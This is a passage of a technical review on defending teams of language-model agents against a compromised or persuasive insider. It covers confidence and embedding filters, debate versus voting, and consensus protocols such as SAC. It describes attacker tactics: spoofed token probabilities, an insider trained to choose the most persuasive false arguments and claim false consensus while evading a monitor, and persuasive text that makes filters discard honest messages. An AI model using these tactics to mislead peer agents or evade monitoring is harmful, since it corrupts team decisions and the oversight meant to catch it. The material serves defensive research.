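measures how unsure the model is at that point. If it gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69. The defense averages the entropy over the most uncertain tokens in a message and turns the result into a confidence score, which is high when the entropy is low.

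The team can then withhold messages with low confidence scores, or attach the score to each message and tell receivers to give less weight to those with low scores. The second option sets no fixed limit on a message's influence.

The confidence-based defense did better than both embedding-based defenses in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it raised average accuracy under the quiet attacks from 38.8% to 52.7%. It helped most against the gradual attack, and it led G-Safeguard by less than three points against provoked disagreement.

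Without filtering, the confidence signal for the quiet attacks also fell, from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third. When the defense withheld doubtful messages from the start, the signal was still 0.75 in the third round, so early filtering seems to help preserve it.

Confidence measures how sure a model is of its wording, not whether its claim is true. An honest agent that has read a poisoned web page may repeat the false claim with high confidence, while one with good reason to be unsure may lose influence over the discussion. The attackers in these experiments were also designed to evade defenses based on embeddings, not confidence scores. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) demonstrates an adaptive attack on models that read images. Small changes to an image lowered the model's confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones, without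 changing any of the answers. A system that filtered answers by confidence then did worse than one with no filter.

The defense also depends on the probabilities being reported honestly. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a controller computes the scores from the models' own outputs. This is reasonable if a trusted company runs every model and the attacker controls only a prompt. But an attacker who runs the compromised agent on their own server can report any probabilities.

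A team could verify that a message came from the stated model and prompt by using the method in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025). This requires a trusted copy of the model, run with the same prompt and random seed, to predict which token the model should have chosen at each step. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match. *DiFR* points out that comparing the model's reported internal values with recomputed ones doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write the text some other way, run it through the model and report the genuine values. Even with the token check, the verifier would have to inspect the prompt, since it might contain the attacker's instructions.

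Some commercial models don't supply token probabilities. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. A user on Google's forum describes the same problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) needs even more access, because it looks for compromised agents in the models' internal activations. The paper tests it on open models.

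### What similarity can still do

Embeddings can help a program count free-text answers, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" probably have similar embeddings. The safest approach is to list the options in advance, assign each message to the option with the nearest embedding, and count the labels. Each label depends on only one message, so a count-based guarantee still applies to the labels.

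The embedding model may still match honest messages to the wrong option, especially with options such as "pay the invoice" and "don't pay the invoice". It helps to choose options that differ by more than a negation or a number. A program can compare account numbers, amounts and dates exactly, without an embedding.

Grouping messages by their closeness to each other is riskier. Suppose a program joins any two answers less than 20 degrees apart and merges groups that share a member. Answers at 0 and 30 degrees then stay separate, but an attacker can link them by sending one at 15 degrees. If five agents give the first answer and four give the second, the attacker's message merges all ten answers into one group and hides the disagreement.

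Similarity filters are also still useful against crude attacks, which can do the most damage to an undefended team. In the accuracy table, the obvious attack reduced the undefended team's accuracy to 21.4%, far lower than any of the quiet attacks did. An attacker who picked the most harmful of the four attacks for each team could reduce accuracy to 21.4% without a defense, 30.2% with either G-Safeguard or GUARDIAN, and 46.8% with the confidence-based defense. A filter can therefore make some quiet attacks more harmful and still improve the worst case, at least among these four attacks.

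## Persuasive messages and multi-round debate

An agent that pays invoices gets this message from a teammate: "The supplier confirmed the new account number by phone this morning." The teammate might have called the supplier, believed a call from a fraudster, or been compromised and called nobody. The receiver should use the new number only if the supplier really confirmed it, but the text is the same in all three cases.

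The example points to a limit on all defenses that examine only the text of a message. The argument has four steps:

1. A distance-based guarantee covers the neighborhood of a clean message, and a compromised agent's message has no clean version.
2. A filter could instead check whether a message looks like something a benign agent would write. But a benign agent might write the same sentence as the liar, either because it is mistaken or because in its situation the claim is true.
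3. A function gives the same output whenever it gets the same text, so it can't accept the sentence from a truthful agent and reject it from a compromised one.
4. The receiver therefore needs something besides the text, such as evidence about the claim or a count of independent sources that support it.

### Testing the steps

The step about clean versions holds for free text and fails only when the range of possible messages is small, as when reports must be a number from 0 to 1.

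The step about benign authors combines two cases that differ in importance. If an honest but mistaken agent would write the same sentence as a malicious one, a filter can't tell the two apart, but rejecting the sentence does no harm because it is false either way. The case of a truthful agent is harder, because a filter that blocks the message about the account number also blocks it when the supplier really did call.

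An attacker may also imitate benign agents imperfectly. The total variation distance between malicious and benign messages is the largest difference, over all sets of messages, between the probability that a malicious message falls in the set and the probability that a benign one does. A filter flags one such set, so its detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.2, a filter that flags 5% of benign messages can catch at most 25% of malicious ones. Lying in every message will eventually make an attacker detectable, but an attacker who needs only one lie can keep the distance close to zero.

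No function of the text can separate truth from lies about facts that the receiver can't look up, derive or remember, such as what a supplier said on the phone. But some messages carry their own proof, so a program can check from the text alone that 17 × 23 is 391, or that each line of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. Exam questions fall in between. A receiver that knows some biology, for example, can compare an argument about a biology question with what it has learned.

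*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) shows how much access to evidence helps agents detect misinformation. GPT-5 wrote misinformation based on news articles, and one malicious agent introduced it into discussions among GPT-4.1 agents that each held part of the true story. The misinformation ended up in 58.9% of the final outputs, but GPT-4.1 spotted all of it when it could read the full article.

A sender's record is another kind of evidence that models respond to. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) told three open models that a message's author was either a professor or a member of the public, with a strong or a poor record on similar questions. In all three models, the record shifted the choice of answer more than the author's title did. Responding to records is helpful if software keeps them. If agents describe their own records, a compromised agent can claim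 a perfect one. Even a true record is weak evidence once an attacker has taken over the agent that earned it.

### Persuasion experiments

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested how a model chooses between a plain truth and a persuasive falsehood. They used questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, such as the belief that sharks can't get cancer. One copy of a model received the correct answer and explained it neutrally. A second copy received a wrong answer and defended it with confidence and emotion. A third copy read both in random order, picked the one it thought correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and ten length limits, from 30 to 300 words.

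The error rate is the share of the judge's choices that were false, with each choice weighted by the judge's confidence. If a judge is wrong once with confidence 0.9 and right three times with confidence 0.6, it errs on 25% of the questions, but its weighted error rate is 0.9/2.7, or 33%. Confidence is the judge's own rating multiplied by the probability the model gave to its choice. In one example where the judge chose wrongly, a rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.736.

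Most of the models were least misled when the answers had 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, Mistral 7B got worse again, while Phi-4 14B stayed fairly steady. Most models were also misled more on ordinary questions than on those designed to be tricky. The setup favors the liar because the truthful side wasn't allowed to persuade. Agarwal and Khanna didn't measure how often the judge would have erred without reading any arguments, so some of its errors may come from misconceptions it already had.

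Ju and colleagues (2026) showed that training and planning can make an insider agent much more persuasive. Their insider learned from recorded debates to simulate the benign agents' responses, and practiced against the simulation. In each round, it writes eight arguments and sends the one that should most increase belief in its wrong answer. The full attack lowered the benign agents' accuracy to 25.4%. Without the training and planning, the same small model lowered it by only about eight points, to 61.0%. The strongest earlier attack that the researchers tested lowered it to 42.8%.

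The insider learned to present derivations that seem to lead to its answer, to sound certain, and to claim that the group has already agreed. A program could refute the last claim by counting answers, but the false derivations are harder to catch. Another language model, asked to read each debate and name the adversary, found the insider in 13.0% of debates, while it detected the strongest earlier attack in 58.7%. It also accused someone in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker. This fits the argument that a good lie looks like an honest contribution, although a stronger monitor might do better.

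Larger models aren't necessarily safe from persuasion. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B ended on the false answer in 83.3% of conversations when it talked one-on-one with an adversary, and in 45.9% when it was in a group of ten with one adversary. Across models, however, adding benign agents changed little on average and made some models do worse.

### Spread without unusual persuasiveness

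False claims can also spread through a team when no agent intends to deceive. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three such agents. Before the debate, one, two or all three agents read a false passage about the question. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, and the tasks covered common sense, facts and moral judgment.

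To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers compared debate with an exposure-matched vote. They drew three independent answers from the same model, showed the false passage to the same number of voters as in the debate, and took the majority answer. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The two agents that did not see the false passage can outvote the third without discussion, using about a tenth of the tokens that debate uses.

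When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points. Discussion can sometimes correct a misinformed majority, which a vote can't do. Llama-3.3 was an exception on common-sense questions, where debate did about 7 points worse than the vote.

Becker and colleagues also found that when uninformed agents disagreed with the misinformed agent, they switched to its answer no more often than to that of an ordinary dissenting peer. This was partly because ordinary dissenters were usually right. But the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers far more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs compared with 7% to 39% for uninformed agents, so it had more chances to persuade them. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first.

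Rhetorical style made little difference. Rewriting a false passage as propaganda, rumor or satire changed the odds of an error by no more than about a third. These results seem to conflict with those of Ju and colleagues because the two experiments test different senders. The trained insider chooses its words for their effect on the listener, unlike agents that pass on a false passage. The untrained insider, which also argued for a wrong answer in every debate, did far less damage than the trained one. Frequent disagreement may therefore explain most accidental spread, while a deliberate attacker can also use persuasion.

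The findings also suggest two easy precautions, which are to keep any one agent from always speaking last and to warn agents that the extra information may be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, a one-sentence warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, and it did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. Becker and colleagues didn't test the warning against an agent that argues strategically.

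*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AI conference AAAI, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about skepticism. It compares teams of seven language-model agents with teams of seven traditional agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly. The traditional teams tolerated at most two or three malicious members, while the language-model teams often reached the right answer with six. The researchers attribute this difference to the language-model agents' stronger skepticism toward errors.

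However, the "malicious" agents in the language-model teams were mostly just weaker models. On math problems, 63% to 71% of the seven agents' answers were correct before any discussion. Even if the one honest agent was always right, more than half of the malicious agents' answers must have been right. The safety questions are better evidence, because most agents started wrong. In a fully connected team, the share of correct answers rose from 27% to 74%. But with a malicious agent at the center of a star-shaped network, it rose only from 23% to 34%. Each task had only ten questions, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak ones badly. The agents may well be skeptical of a weaker model's mistakes, but these experiments don't show how they handle an argument written to persuade them.

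### What discussion adds to a vote

If discussion exposes a team to persuasion, its benefits have to justify the risk. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several kinds of debate among five agents with a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Model | One agent | Best debate setup | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
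| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the tally, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round it adds one point for every answer it reads. Suppose an agent's belief in the correct answer is p, its tally totals A, and it reads n answers from agents that on average hold the same belief. The expected new belief is

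(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. In debate, this means that a single round of arguments can make agents more or less likely to be right, but discussion doesn't change their chances on average.

A compromised agent breaks the condition, because its answers don't follow the team's average belief. Suppose a team of seven includes one agent that always gives the same wrong answer, and each benign agent adds all seven answers to its tally, including its own. The expected new belief is then

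(pA + 6p) / (A + 7)

which is always less than p. If A starts at 7 and p at 0.70, the expected belief falls to 0.65 after one round and 0.60 after three. The agents in this model only count answers, so an argument that persuades could do more damage.

The model ignores arguments, which is also its main weakness. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a rival theory in which debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. Some formal debate protocols also have proofs in favor of honest debaters. But *TRACE* (2026) points out that these proofs assume optimal play and a specified judge, so they don't cover ordinary discussions between language models.

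Choi and colleagues looked for ways to bias debate toward correct answers. When they locked an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B rose to between 82% and 84%, but this requires knowing the correct answer. Two practical versions, which favored the previous round's majority answer, averaged about 74% to 76%, slightly less than a vote without debate.

Discussion can help much more when agents can check each other's reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Each puzzle contains everything needed to check an argument. Debate raised the share of four-character puzzles that a team solved completely from 17% to 69%, and of eight-character puzzles from 3% to 36%. Individual agents improved too, so the gain didn't come only from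 combining their answers. The teams mixed strong and weak models, which may also have helped, since the weaker agents could learn from the stronger ones.

Even on these puzzles, agents rarely resisted a wrong majority, correcting themselves in 3.6% to 34.4% of such cases, depending on the model. When the majority was right, agents who agreed with it ended up correct more than 97% of the time. All the agents were honest, so an attacker who can create the appearance of a majority may be able to mislead agents without a good argument.

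### One compromised agent among seven

Suppose seven agents, one of them compromised, answer a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. Before reading each other's messages, five benign agents vote for A, while the other benign agent and the compromised agent vote for B. A leads 5 to 2, so changing any one vote would still leave A with a majority.

The agents then discuss the question for one round. All six benign agents read the compromised agent's argument for B, and two of them switch to B, which now wins 4 to 3. If the argument had persuaded all six, the vote would have been 7 to 0 for B, and a program that still allowed for only one corrupted vote would have certified the wrong answer with the largest possible margin.

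One agent is compromised throughout, but the proof depends on how many votes could have been different had the attacker written something else. That number is one before the discussion and seven after a round in which every agent reads every other agent's messages.

The attacker's influence spreads more slowly in a sparser network. If the seven agents sit in a ring and read only their two neighbors' messages, that influence travels one agent farther in each direction per round. The table applies the vote thresholds from Ablated Message Ensemble to the votes the attacker can influence, assuming that the models answer deterministically.

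| Rounds of discussion in a ring | Votes the attacker may have influenced | Votes needed to show support from an uninfluenced agent | Lead needed to fix the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Impossible |
| 3 | 7 | Impossible | Impossible |

After one round, only a unanimous vote guarantees the winner, and the compromised agent can prevent unanimity by voting for something else. After three rounds, neither guarantee holds. The effect of the attack by Ju and colleagues also depended on how the agents were connected. In a game where agents try to agree on a number, the compromised agent had no effect when it was connected to only one agent at the end of a chain.

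Another agent can repeat the attacker's claim in its own words, so blocking the compromised agent after the first round may be too late. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) similarly argues that monitoring only the original sender misses influence that travels through its peers.

Honest agents lose their independence in discussion as well. Batra and colleagues measured this with three copies of the same model. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' chances of being right, the team is worth

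3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. This equals 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters on questions where they had initially disagreed. Agents that reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without reading each other's were worth 1.70 to 2.10. In the shorter, three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than without communication.

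Peers' messages often influence an agent before it starts to reason about them. The researchers made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the agents that would go on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new one. For agents that reconsidered alone, the figure was 13% to 35%. Telling agents to think carefully about a suspicious message may therefore come too late.

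*PACE* (2026) gives a simple model of the process in which each agent sometimes copies a random teammate's answer. Suppose seven agents are each right 70% of the time and copy with a probability of 30% per round. A majority vote on their first answers is right 87% of the time. After one round of copying, the seven agents are equivalent to 4.7 independent voters, and after twelve rounds they are equivalent to 1.4. The agents' average accuracy stays at 70%, and the majority's accuracy falls toward that level because all seven eventually hold the same agent's original answer.

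Agreement doesn't always do this much harm. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) gives an example in which five agents, each wrong 30% of the time, average their answers and all adopt the result. Their votes are then perfectly correlated but wrong only 16.3% of the time, the same rate as a majority vote on their first answers. How much the team loses depends on how agents combine what they read, but in either case, five matching votes after the discussion aren't five separate confirmations.

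The simplest way to preserve a count-based guarantee is to vote before the discussion. According to Choi and colleagues' results, this often doesn't reduce accuracy. For tasks that need discussion, a team could split into groups that don't exchange messages. If seven agents form groups of three, two and two, one compromised agent can corrupt only one group's answer, and the other two groups win if they agree. But each agent then hears from fewer teammates, and two compromised agents in different groups could outvote the third group.

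Another approach is to hide wrong messages before the next round, as in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026). This limits the spread of errors, but it depends on identifying which messages are wrong, and a persuasive one may go undetected.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a protocol in which agents discuss but each filters what it reads. An agent ignores up to F neighbors whose answers it scores below its own. With seven agents and six rounds, SAC needs 91 model calls.

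SAC also requires that, for any two groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbors outside its own group. This keeps a group from being so isolated that filtering could cut it off. A fully connected team of seven meets the condition for F = 3. A ring doesn't meet it even for F = 1, because in two separate groups of three adjacent agents, no agent has more than one neighbor outside its group.

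The condition therefore calls for a dense network, while the ring example favors a sparse one. Dense connections help correct answers survive the filtering, but they also let the attacker reach every agent in the first round. SAC leaves this exposure in place and relies on receivers to recognize bad answers.

The experiments show that SAC can protect strong agents from wrong answers. On 500 math problems in a fully connected team, it raised the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 72% and the weak but honest agents' accuracy from 42% to 55%. In a test on competition math, four agents using GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries that repeated a weak model's answers. After discussion, the honest majority was right on 93% of the problems with SAC, compared with 10% with CP-WBFT, Zheng and colleagues' confidence-based protocol.

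All four GPT-5.6-sol agents had the right answer to every problem before the discussion, so a plain vote at that point would have beaten the three adversaries 4 to 3 each time and scored 100%. SAC made the discussion much safer, but on this task the team would have done better to vote without discussing.

Persuasive text could make the filter discard honest messages and keep false ones. Suppose F is 3 and each of four honest agents scores its own answer 0.8, the other honest answers 0.7 and three attackers' persuasive but false answers 0.9. Each honest agent then discards the messages from its three honest neighbors and reads only the attackers' messages. Both of SAC's theorems still hold. The guarantee about scores holds because the false answers score higher than the honest ones. The other theorem guarantees that some agent's messages can still reach the whole team after filtering, but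 that agent may be an attacker.

The theorem about scores also requires the receiver to be reliable. SAC removes only answers that score below the agent's own, so a weak agent that scores its own answer 0.2 will keep a false answer it scores 0.3, even if it scores every reliable answer 0.9.

To test the filters on persuasive text, Ju and colleagues adapted SAC and two others to debates between three benign agents and the insider they had trained. Without an attack, the benign agents were about 68% accurate under each filter.

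| Defense | What it relies on | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.4% |
| CP-WBFT | How confident the sender's model is in its answer | 32.3% |
| SAC | The receiver's score for the message | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | How many teammates give the same answer | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | The benign agents' resistance to persuasion | 68.8% |

SAC recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the attack. W-MSR was designed to drop extreme numbers, and a version that drops the dissenting answer with the least support did better than SAC. This version ignores how convincing an argument is, so better writing can't directly improve an answer's chances of being kept. Like a vote, it can also drop a correct minority view.

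Adversarial training changes the agents instead of filtering their messages. Ju and colleagues recorded debates with an earlier version of the insider and sampled several replies from the benign agents' model in each situation. They then trained the model to prefer replies that matched the answer the same agent had given when there was no attack. The trained agents were 68.1% accurate under the strongest earlier attack and 71.3% accurate without any attack. They don't need to identify the liar, because they rely more on what they would have concluded without it. This works for exam questions, but an agent that knows nothing about a supplier's phone call has no such conclusion to fall back on. The method also has no robustness certificate, and it wasn't tested against a new insider trained to attack the hardened agents.
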